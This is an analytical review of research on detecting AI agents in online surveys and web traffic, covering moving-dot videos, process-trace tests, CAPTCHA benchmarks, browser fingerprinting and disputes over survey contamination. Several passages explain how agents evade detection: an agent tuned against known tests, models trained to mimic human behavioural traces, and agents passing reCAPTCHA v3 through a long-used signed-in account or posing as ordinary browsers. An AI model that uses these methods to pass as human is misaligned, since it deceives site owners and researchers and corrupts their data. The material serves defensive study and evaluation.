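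The survey also included a drawing in the style of a famous illusion that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, but this drawing showed only a duck. Agents wrongly identified it as the illusion in up to 43% of runs, depending on the agent, though GPT-4o and Manus never did. Like a reverse shibboleth, the question exploits what a model has learned. To pass, however, the model has to detect that the drawing differs from the famous one, and claiming to know less doesn't help.

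The agents' written answers differed from people's more than their ratings or timing did. Rilla and colleagues compared the agents' text with that of 3,242 people who had taken the same survey, including the five things each person associated with AI. Text from the freely available models was furthest from the human average, and text from the commercial agents was closest. Because these are group averages, researchers can't use them to work out how many individual fakes they could identify by reading the answers.

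#### An agent that knew the questions

Zhang and colleagues also invited independent experts to build agents that could complete the survey undetected. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents failed every time. A test of how respondents typed was enough on its own to catch all six, so the questions may not have been what stopped them. Another designer knew exactly what the tests were and could try agents on the survey repeatedly. Four of the five effective tests never caught the final version of this designer's agent. The designer did not try to evade the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because doing so would have violated the terms and conditions of web browsers.

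That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Westwood's figure of five cents was for a much simpler program. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way, and advise researchers to keep varying their tests so that agent designers cannot prepare for them. However, someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, the 52 fake answers needed to change the result of the poll with the widest margin among Westwood's seven would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts into the sample.

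### Numbers visible only in motion

A survey can also ask a very easy question but make its content hard for software to perceive. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, hide a number in a short video. The number and its background are both made of random black and white dots, so any single frame looks like noise. The two move differently, so people see the number as soon as the video plays.

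In an online survey, 181 of 182 people typed the right number, taking an average of 10.7 seconds including the instructions. All 27 students who took the test in a supervised laboratory also passed. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, each failed all ten attempts, and explaining the trick to them did not help. Gemini confidently gave numbers that did not appear in the video. GPT-5-Thinking spent several minutes writing programs to analyse the video, then gave up.

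Ten failures are limited evidence, because a model that passed a quarter of the time would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about 6% of the time, and these attempts all used the same number. Experiments with similar videos provide much stronger evidence. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) made 451 videos that hide words, objects and scenes in moving noise. People identified 98% of them, while none of the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified any.

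Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, tested newer agents on 600 puzzles of this kind, though not on DOT-BI itself. Each puzzle was a three-second looping clip with six possible answers. Some clips hid four characters, some a rotating object, and others a person's movements shown only as points of light. People were right 99.6% of the time, while the best agent scored 16.8%, almost exactly what guessing would give. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which predate GPT-6 Astra.

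The gap is far wider than on any spatial puzzle in *TuringSpace*, but part of it may come from the agents' reliance on screenshots, an objection Ding and colleagues raised about earlier animated puzzles. Screenshots don't fully explain the gap, because the video models in *Time Blindness* received the clips and still failed.

Specialised software may be able to do the task. Upadhyay and colleagues cite research in which a program modelled on the brain's motion detection picked out moving dots as well as people did, although 40 modern motion-tracking networks failed. Bleeker and Gotsch acknowledge that a specialised program comparing frames dot by dot might find the number. Both teams have published the code that generates their tests, so developers could use either to produce training data.

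The test excludes blind people. Bleeker and Gotsch also advise showing a warning before it, because they have not established whether the flickering dots could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

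## Experiments on tests that watch behaviour or inspect the browser

The moving-dot videos work only while software cannot find the hidden number. Other tests are designed on the assumption that a machine will get the right answer, so they examine how it got there or which browser and account it used. HLL's rules about the process trace sharply lowered the models' scores, but nobody tested those rules on people.

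### Thirty short tasks from psychology

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as AI agents. Their Process Turing Test has 30 tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, covering memory, perception, planning and decisions. Each takes less than a minute. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept the results of 97, after dropping runs with technical problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did all the tasks 50 times, for a total of 150 agent runs. At each step the agent received a screenshot and returned a decision, which a separate program carried out in the browser.

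One task shows two rows of five face-down tiles, each hiding a number from 0 to 100, and the player has to say which row has the higher numbers overall. The player turns over one tile at a time and can answer after any of them. They lose points for each tile turned over and earn a bonus for a right answer. An ordinary mark would record only how often the player was right. The process trace also shows how many tiles they turned over, how much that number varied between rounds, whether they favoured one row, and whether they turned over more when the rows were close. The trace would make it easy to tell apart two players who are each right in eight rounds out of ten, if one stops after two tiles when the difference looks obvious and the other always turns over six.

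For each of the 30 tasks, Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts runs into human and machine, and tested it on runs it had not seen. They measured its success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person's run as more human than a randomly chosen agent's run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. On the 13 tasks where the agents' scores did not differ reliably from people's, the average AUC was 0.55 when the classifier had only the scores and 0.88 when it had the process traces. On the other 17 tasks the figures were 0.80 and 0.87, so the traces were about equally informative whether or not the agents matched people's scores.

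A site's owner needs to know how many people the test would turn away, and an AUC does not give that directly. If the classifier's ratings of people and agents formed two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off that refused 5% of people would let in about half of the agents. A stricter cut-off that let in only 20% of agents would refuse about 20% of people. A single one-minute task would therefore work poorly on its own, though it could add to other evidence.

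The classifier also had advantages that a website would lack. It had trained on other runs by the same three agents, so the experiment does not show how well it would recognise an unfamiliar one. The people and the agents also received different instructions. In the tile task, people read that every flip lost them points, but the agents' written instructions did not mention a penalty. An agent that turned over too many tiles may not have known to limit its flips, unless the screenshot made the penalty clear. In a memory task, people saw coloured squares flash up and disappear. The agents' instructions refer to one picture with the squares and another without them, which suggests that the agents could see both when they answered. None of the published instructions told the agents to behave like people, although a persona prompt made a large difference in the conversational Turing tests.

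The equal scores also depend on the set-up. Two of the tasks were photograph CAPTCHAs rebuilt for the experiment, and agents did as well as people on them. Roundtable's earlier *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by three of the same researchers, tested the same three models on Google's real reCAPTCHA v2. In 75 trials, with several puzzles allowed in each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. When one object was spread over several squares of a picture, none of them solved more than 2% of the puzzles. GPT-5 kept clicking and unclicking the same squares until its time ran out. A right answer was therefore still some evidence of a human user on the real puzzles, but not on the rebuilt ones.

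### Training a model to leave a human trace

An attacker who knows which behaviour a test measures can train a model to imitate that behaviour. Rmus and colleagues tried this on three tasks that they could present as text: the tile task, a gambling game with four decks of cards, and a card-sorting game whose hidden rule changes without warning. They used five freely available models of different sizes.

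One form of training taught a model to predict each of a person's choices. Small errors can add up, so that each choice looks plausible but the whole run of choices does not. The other form added a penalty for the whole run. For each measured habit, the training program subtracted the average for people from the model's value, divided the result by the standard deviation among people, and squared it. For example, if people repeat their last choice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model that does so 60% of the time gets a penalty of 4, and one that does so 45% of the time gets a penalty of 0.25.

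The researchers then checked how often a classifier mistook the trained models for people. They also used measures and tasks that were not part of the training. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Training | Trained task, trained measures | Trained task, other measures | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating each choice | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Imitating choices and overall habits | 66% | 39% | 20% |

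Before training, the same five models passed as human about 11% of the time. GPT-5 passed 7.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. After training, the largest model passed 90.5% of the time on a task whose measures it had trained on, but only 18% of the time on new tasks. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from over 160 experiments, passed 44% of the time on the three tasks. Broad training on human behaviour therefore helps somewhat, and training for a particular test helps much more on that test but hardly carries over to new ones.

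This gives a test's designer a reason to keep changing the tasks, which Rmus and colleagues suggest doing automatically. Such a test would also have an advantage over an ordinary CAPTCHA, because no program can generate real people's traces as training data. The attacker has to pay people for them, though perhaps not much. Each model in the experiment learned from the runs of 50 people or fewer. At $16.50 an hour, the rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment, a minute from each of 50 people costs about $14 before fees. The site's owner also has to collect human runs for each new task, because a classifier needs examples to recognise a human trace.

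The three tasks involved only choices, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to imitate a person's mouse movements or typing rhythm, which commercial products also examine. It also does not show how the classifier would treat someone with a tremor or a poor memory, because all 97 people came from one recruitment platform and the paper does not report results for such groups.

### Comparisons by companies that sell detection

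The Process Turing Test paper has four authors. Three work for Proof of Human, a company formerly called Roundtable, which sells bot detection, and the fourth, Thomas Griffiths, is at Princeton University. The company profits if customers believe that behaviour can reveal machines. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* goes further than the paper, claiming that scaling up AI will only widen the gap between people and models. But the company's own training experiment shows that deliberate imitation can narrow the gap, at least on a known task.

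The same company, Roundtable, compares its product with four competitors in *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*: reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Cloudflare's Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro. The bots filled in a sign-up form, a survey, a product review and a form that unlocks an article, and took part in a short psychological experiment. They were simple scripts, tools that take control of a person's own browser, and AI agents, in equal numbers. Each kind of bot attempted each task ten times against each product, which makes 150 sessions per product and 750 in all.

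Detection rates ranged from 33% for Cloudflare's product to 87% for Roundtable's, with Google's at 69%. Roundtable advertises these figures on Product Hunt's *Roundtable* page. But no people took part in the comparison, as Roundtable acknowledges, so it does not show how many customers each product would turn away. A product that flagged every visitor as a bot would have scored 100%. Roundtable also counted a session as caught whenever hCaptcha displayed a puzzle, unless the agent solved it. Many agents declined to try, although most could solve the puzzles easily when they tried, so hCaptcha's score is an upper limit. None of the bots had been adapted to defeat a particular product.

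In October 2026 the company published another comparison of five products, with a different pattern of results. hCaptcha and Turnstile stopped simple scripts and missed most agents, while reCAPTCHA v3 caught most agents and missed a disguised script. The reCAPTCHA v3 result is hard to reconcile with an earlier paper from Roundtable. *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* had reported that reCAPTCHA v3 "fails to detect AI agents using real browser environments" and used OpenAI's Operator agent as an illustration. Google may have changed its product in the meantime, or the agents may have run in different browsers.

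The companies that lose these comparisons have their own data. hCaptcha (2026) says recent attacks show that its puzzles are still highly effective against bots and agents, and that the puzzles also help by slowing attackers down and raising their costs. A detector can miss many agents in a short trial and still make a large attack too slow to be worthwhile, but hCaptcha is judging a product it sells. A third seller, Resemble AI, reports even more extreme figures. According to Rijo (2026), six rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of the disguised AI agents in the company's test, while its own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo points out that the company gave neither a sample size nor an error rate for people. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the product recognises agents or just flags many visitors, including people.

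### What decides a background score

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University ran live versions of reCAPTCHA, hCaptcha and Turnstile on their own pages. They first tested the seven solver services, running 100 trials per service for each type of check it supported. A trial counted as a pass only if the supplier's own verification system accepted the result.

All seven services passed both versions of reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that offered Turnstile always passed it too. Only two services handled hCaptcha. Both always passed its easy version, but on the hard version one passed every time and the other 58% of the time. Apart from that 58% result, the services beat every puzzle-based test they supported. On reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no puzzle, their pass rates ranged from 0% to 63% and averaged 23%. Three services never reached the usual threshold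 score of 0.5.

Ousat and colleagues explain that a solver service can pass a puzzle's answer to its customer but mostly can't pass on a visitor's history. reCAPTCHA v3 scores the browsing session itself, and a session on a solver service's computer has little history to support a good score. This matters because many sites depend on the score. Among about 350,000 popular home pages, the team found 35,786 that used one of the four products they looked for, and 67% of those used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number of sites is probably higher, since most such checks are on sign-up and login pages.

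Unlike a solver service, an agent controls the browser it uses. The team tested four agents, changing only the browser and account each one used, and made 20 attempts in each condition. The table shows how many of the four agents passed each check.

| Check | Agent's standard browser | Ordinary Chrome, private window | Ordinary Chrome, new account | Ordinary Chrome, long-used account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
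| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Invisible Turnstile | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On reCAPTCHA v3, every agent scored 0.1 in the first three conditions. With a long-used account, they scored 0.7 to 1.0 on successful runs, and the few failures occurred because an agent did not finish the login form. Agents also needed the account to pass invisible reCAPTCHA v2, but two failed even with it. (One passage of the paper states that all four passed, but its detailed results contradict this.) The account made no difference on Turnstile, where passing depended on whether the browser was an ordinary one and on how the agent's actions reached the page.

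These results suggest that the company's two findings about reCAPTCHA v3 could both be right. The check may catch most agents in a fresh browser but miss the same agents in a browser that someone has used for years. The results also cast doubt on Roundtable's explanation for the ranking in its first comparison, that products do better when they analyse behaviour as well as the device. The four agents typed and clicked differently, one of them without moving a pointer at all, yet reCAPTCHA v3 accepted all four once they had the account. Behaviour may still matter elsewhere. Ousat and colleagues cite older experiments in which programs learned human-like mouse movements and passed up to 99.6% of the time. Google keeps its formula secret and may weigh the evidence differently now or on other sites.

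Using a better model made no difference to the verdict. The team combined two of the agents with four language models and made 100 login attempts with each combination. Depending on the combination, 55% to 99% of attempts reached the end of the form, and all of those scored at least 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would not have stopped any of them, but might well have blocked some customers.

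The cost of such an attack also depends on how long an account lasts. A solver service charges at most half a cent for each puzzle, whereas an attacker needs to obtain an account only once. An account that cost A dollars and lasted for n attempts would add A/n dollars to the cost of each attempt. At $20 and 10,000 attempts, that is a fifth of a cent. Both figures are hypothetical, and an account might not last for 10,000 attempts. The experiment involved hundreds of logins on the researchers' own pages, and does not show how long an account would keep its standing if someone used it to open thousands of others. Google can see activity across many sites and might lower the score.

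### Evidence of a person and evidence of an ordinary account

A score that depends on account history is good evidence that somebody has used this account and this browser normally for a long time, but weak evidence that a person is at the keyboard now. The process trace in the tile task comes entirely from the present visit, so it gives no evidence of whether the visitor has an established account.

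Of the unmodified agents that Ousat and colleagues tested, only one consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. It ran in a browser where a person had signed in to an ordinary account. Letting that agent in does not harm a railway, which could hold the account's owner responsible, but it does harm a survey company that wants the owner's own opinions.

Relying on browsing history could also lead a test to reject real people. Someone with a new computer, or someone who opens a private window before visiting a clinic's website, has no history. Ousat and colleagues tested no people, so they cannot say whether such a visitor would also score 0.1, but W3C's reports that blocking cookies could bring up a puzzle suggest that the risk is real.

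A browser's description of itself is even weaker evidence. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace that received 414,210 visits from bots that posed as AI agents while testing stolen passwords. It also describes a real AI agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Many sites therefore look for evidence beyond what the visitor volunteers. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with automated browsers and recorded what the pages tried to read. Of the sites they could scan, 46% checked for at least one signal whose only legitimate use is to reveal automation.

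Those signals reveal little about a person. The privacy objection is to fingerprinting, which Gundelach and colleagues found that commercial detectors use alongside them. Fingerprinting collects details such as the installed fonts, the screen's dimensions and the way the machine handles graphics and sound. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they can distinguish one browser from a great many others, and a company that can recognise a browser on every site can track its owner across the web. Detectors also use these details to judge whether a visitor looks ordinary, so someone who withholds them to protect their privacy is trusted less and may face extra puzzles or a locked page.

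Suppliers can answer that they need the details only briefly and pass on only a number. That limits what the site's owner learns, but visitors still have to trust the supplier and cannot check what it keeps. Ousat and colleagues would prefer to tie trust to a particular device, using Apple and Google services that verify it, so that an attacker could not easily reuse an account elsewhere. But access would then depend on owning a device that one of those companies approves. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* reports that Cloudflare is developing a protocol with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify to deal with bots without CAPTCHAs.

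Tests of behaviour avoid the need for a long history, but they raise a privacy problem of their own. Rmus and colleagues chose several tasks that psychologists use to measure people. Digit recall comes from a standard intelligence test, and the tile task from a 2006 study of impulsiveness in current and former drug users. One minute of either would reveal little about an individual. A supplier that gave such tasks to the same person on hundreds of sites could learn much more, even though the person had agreed only to prove that she was not a robot.

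Bot detection can also hinder researchers who study tracking, because they too rely on automated browsers. Gundelach and colleagues found that their browsers were blocked on 6.8% to 15.2% of sites, depending on the configuration, and they attribute 82% of the blocks to bot detection. They also reviewed 81 published studies of web privacy and security and found that 83% did not report how many sites had blocked the researchers' software.

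## Field measurements: how much automated work gets through

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which visitors were machines because they had started the machines themselves. The owner of a real survey or website sees only which visitors a detector flags, so she counts any machine it misses as a person.

If a share p of respondents are machines, and a detector catches a share s of the machines and wrongly flags a share f of the people, the detector flags ps + (1 − p)f of all respondents, which can be far from p. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested existing text detectors on survey answers written by agents imitating particular real respondents. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the best detector in each condition caught 12% of the agents on average. With those error rates, a detector would flag 5% of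 responses in a survey with no machines and 6.4% in a survey where a fifth of the respondents were machines, a difference of about three responses in 200.

Detectors can also mistake people for machines. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney concluded that people had produced less than 3% of the responses in their sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they had treated failed attention checks as a sign of a bot, although people fail such checks at similar rates. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied MTurk accounts with a history of bad data. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name, and video interviews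 confirmed that suspected bots were people. But those studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before Westwood showed that a language model could complete surveys convincingly by itself.

### The dispute over surveys

In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues reported signs that synthetic respondents were already taking part in psychology experiments. They ran a reaction-time task with 39 participants from Prolific. For comparison, they simulated bots by drawing random reaction times from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the real data.

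People's reaction times usually differ from such a simulation in three ways. They include a long tail of slow responses, they vary more in conditions where people are slower on average, and each one tends to resemble those just before it. Several participants' data lacked one or more of these features. Van der Stigchel and colleagues called for researchers to check all online reaction-time data in this way, including data already published. But they had no independent evidence that any participant was a machine, and the suspicious features did not all occur in the same participants.

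Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied in the same issue of *PNAS* with a letter, calling AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial" in its title. Zhang and colleagues describe the letter as an initial audit of one platform, with AI use detected from typing speed and pasting. According to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Westwood and Frederick also projected that a result would be inflated by 2.3 percentage points if 4.4% of responses were AI-assisted. Evidence from typing and pasting doesn't support the claim about bots in reaction-time experiments, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer leaves the same trace.

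Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar offline task and found the concerns about bots unfounded. He also argued that building a bot for any one task would cost more than it could earn. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues agreed that their markers could not establish that bots were present. They kept their warning, however, and supported it with videos of bots performing three typical experiments. They had made these bots by prompting alone, which weakens Chetverikov's argument about cost.

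In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a chatbot for some answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that join a survey company's panel and work there unaided. They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second kind, but that his warning about online surveys depends on agents surviving in a panel. Companies such as Prolific track each account over time and check its device, so an agent would need a credible history as well as good answers. Litman compares the difference to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. But his own team found people buying and selling MTurk worker accounts on Facebook, so an attacker may not have to build a history from nothing.

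Both sides also complain that they cannot check the other's evidence. Rothschild and colleagues point out that Westwood withheld his program's code, and that Westwood and Frederick published neither their questionnaire nor their method of sampling and analysis. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood said that nobody can verify Prolific's figures because the company has not given outside researchers its detector. He had declined an invitation to work on Prolific's study, noting the company's financial stake in the outcome. The *Reply to Westwood* has five authors, one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it. *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves.

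### Fully automated respondents

Prolific's detector looks for signs that software is operating the browser. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), by a researcher at the company, describes a test its staff ran on the detector. Four commercial AI agents and one that Prolific had built to avoid detection each completed a survey 25 times. The detector caught all 125 runs and, according to Retraction Watch, flagged none of the 124 surveys that people completed.

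Other tests in the same survey show how much a field estimate can depend on the detector. Google's reCAPTCHA, with the threshold set at 0.9, caught 96% of the agents but also flagged 7% of the people. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but flagged 29% of the people. A researcher who relied on the illusions would conclude that nearly a third of respondents were machines even on a platform with no agents.

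Prolific's perfect score doesn't rule out errors either. There were no false alarms among 124 people, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. These people had Prolific's highest approval ratings, so they may have been easier to recognise as genuine than ordinary participants. The 125 automated runs came from only five agents, and the company that built the detector built one of them.

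Gordon and his colleagues then used the detector on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that it flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Since the detector could wrongly flag up to 2.4% of people, the results from the other platforms are consistent with either no agents or some agents of a kind that it misses.

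Gordon doubts that even the flagged MTurk respondents were language models. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three chatbots his team gave the survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. He thinks the flagged responses came from the simple scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades. This seems plausible for the responses the detector caught, but it doesn't tell us about the ones the detector missed, which would look like answers from unusually good respondents.

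Zhang and colleagues got higher figures by counting respondents as possible AI if they failed any of their five effective tests. The table shows their results and an estimate of the share of respondents that were machines, adjusted for the 2.4% of verified people who also failed. The estimate assumes that the tests catch every machine and that other people fail no more often than the verified people did.

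| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests | Estimated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

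Prolific's 6.0% is not statistically distinguishable from the rate among people tested in person. The second assumption is doubtful for the other platforms, because research assistants watched the in-person group, while someone at home can look up an answer or paste in text. That may explain much of the difference from Prolific's study, whose detector looks for automated browsers. MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, was by far the worst source in both studies.

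Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the in-person group. Without the flagged respondents, MTurk's average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's. The flagged responses therefore changed the result. But people who use chatbots to answer surveys would presumably also call the practice acceptable, so the ratings don't show how many of the flagged respondents were agents.

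CloudResearch's own estimate is far lower. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Jonathan Robinson writes that the company has begun to detect fully autonomous agents, but they make up less than 0.1% of traffic on its platforms. Most were crude, and a handful were "genuinely impressive". He does not disclose how the company detects them, and the company sells its detection. The estimate is consistent with the 10.8% in the table only if nearly all the respondents who failed on Connect were people, or if the company misses most of the agents.

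A survey open to anyone with a public link has none of a panel's protections. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. It had received 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, as an increase of that size is hard to explain by ordinary patients finding the link.

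### People who consult a chatbot

Sehgal and colleagues looked for AI use in people's ChatGPT histories, which avoided the problem of detecting it from their answers. They asked people who had donated their histories for an earlier study to share their Prolific records. This gave them 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

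The team found 12,564 submissions during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer required by the study, and it flagged 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total. In a sample of 100, its classifications matched a human reader's 88% of the time. The model cannot have missed much assistance in these histories, because the rate would have been only 1.76% even if all 12,564 submissions had involved such help.

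Of the workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.40%. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

The difference between counting workers and counting submissions explains part of the disagreement with earlier estimates. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that about a third of some 800 Prolific users admitted to using AI on open-ended questions, but that figure includes anyone who has ever done so. The type of task also matters, because people are more tempted to use a chatbot when a question asks for a paragraph than when it asks for a row of ratings. Rilla and colleagues' *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*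 (2025) reports evident signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions at their own laboratory, including some from respondents who wrote that they don't experience confusion as humans do.

The 1% could be too low or too high for Prolific as a whole. More than three-quarters of the 408 workers also used other AI services, whose records the team did not collect. If they had used those as often as ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate would be about 2%. The study also left out people who rarely use ChatGPT, which could make the rate too high. Someone who ran an agent on dozens of accounts would be unlikely to donate the evidence, so the result is weak evidence about full automation.

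Sehgal and colleagues surveyed another 2,500 Prolific workers to check how common AI assistance is among ordinary members. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study. Other workers saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Adding the statement about AI to a list raised the average count by 0.14, which implies that about 14% had used it. The difference between the two figures is not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that embarrassment made people hide their AI use.

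Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. The visible instructions had prohibited AI in 60 of the assisted cases, and the workers were paid in all 60. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's separate chatbot-use detector would not screen because it examines only open-ended answers.

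How much harm AI answers do depends on what a study measures. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. If the loss is proportional, assistance in 1% of responses would reduce the effect to about 0.396, a difference few studies could detect. A poll in a close race is more vulnerable. Westwood calculates that as few as ten fake answers could change which candidate led. But people who use a chatbot to save effort have no common reason to favour one candidate.

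### Traffic to websites

The figures for web traffic are much higher, but they count something different. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced in June 2026 that automated programs were making more requests for web pages than people were, which he had not expected until the end of 2027. He put the automated share at 57.5%, and TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* reports that it had been as high as 62% within the previous week. The count covers requests for pages on Cloudflare's network and, according to Digital Applied (2026), leaves out video streaming, email and games.

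One busy program can outweigh many visitors in such a count. If 1,000 people open ten pages each and one program copies 13,500 pages for a search engine, 57% of the requests are automated. That program doesn't need an account and may never meet a screening test. Prince attributes the change to agents, but VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* cites Cloudflare's review of 2025, in which AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests on average. Other bots were already ahead of people at the start of that year. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports that the French security company Thales puts automated traffic at 53% in 2026 and says it overtook human traffic in 2023. No company can observe all web traffic, and there is no standard way to count it.

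HUMAN Security, which sells fraud protection, concentrates on AI. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) reports that AI-driven traffic on the company's network grew by 187% between January and December 2025, and that traffic from agents grew by 7,851% in a year. Agent traffic therefore reached about 80 times its starting level, which the company's summary does not give. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total. Two-thirds of the AI traffic came from programs collecting training data, and HUMAN suggests that a peak in October reflected developers gathering text before releasing new models.

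About 2.3% of the agents' activity took place on checkout pages. This is some evidence that agents now do things on websites that only people were once expected to do, but it does not show how many got past a test to do so. HUMAN assigns most AI traffic to named programs such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Agents that pose as ordinary browsers are harder to count, and Osmonbekov notes that they routinely get past traditional filters. The figures are therefore most likely to leave out the agents that matter most to a screening test.

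She also cites a University of Bamberg study to show that detectors misfire on 7% to 15% of real traffic. The numbers match those from a study by Gundelach and colleagues, which used automated browsers to visit websites. If that is the study she means, the blocks were mostly correct detections, and the figure does not measure how many people websites turn away.

Commercial interests pull these estimates in different directions. Cloudflare and HUMAN sell protection from automated traffic, so a high figure helps their sales. Prolific sells access to human respondents, so it benefits from a low one. CloudResearch has both interests. It reports very few agents on its own platforms. In *The Bot Olympics*, however, it puts fraudulent or unusable responses at 30% to 40% of all online surveys, attributes them mostly to organised groups of people, and advertises tools to screen them out.

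hCaptcha supports its claim that puzzles still work with figures from customers. In its post of February 2026, it writes that it regularly sees total attack volume fall by 70% to 90% after a site installs its enterprise product, even where the site already used other protection. The company does not give the number of sites, the share of attacks that still succeed or the share of people it turns away. Sites may also be most likely to buy protection during an unusually heavy attack, and in that case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

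Even if the product caused the whole reduction, some or all of it may have come from the product's invisible checks rather than its puzzles. The post also says the company discards or changes puzzles when software starts to solve them more often. The company must therefore measure how often software passes, and those pass rates would be better evidence than the fall in attacks. Still, the claim is compatible with the experiments of Ousat and colleagues, in which only two of seven solver services handled hCaptcha at all. A puzzle that some services can pass may still lead many attackers to choose an easier site.

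### Audits with planted agents

An auditor could settle part of the survey dispute by adding known agents and known people to a live survey without telling the detector's operators which is which. CloudResearch has set up a similar contest that offers $50,000 for an agent that escapes detection. A research team at MIT mixes 500 runs of an agent with 500 verified people, keeps the answer key, and publishes both the share of agents caught and the share of people wrongly flagged. CloudResearch plans to repeat the contest every three months because a working detector may fail a month later.

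With no false alarms among 500 people, the auditors could be fairly confident that the true false-alarm rate was below about 0.6%, a much tighter limit than Prolific's test allows. According to slides published by Quirk's (2026), each entrant's automated runs all come from the same agent, so the 500 runs show how reliably a detector catches that agent but not how it would do against 500 different ones.

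The contest also places its agents directly in the survey, so it doesn't test the main objection of Rothschild and colleagues. They question whether agents can hold accounts on a real platform, at a scale that matters, without anyone noticing. A platform's managers could test this by letting auditors enrol agents as ordinary members and not telling the fraud team for several months. The auditors would then measure the share of these agents still delivering data at the end.

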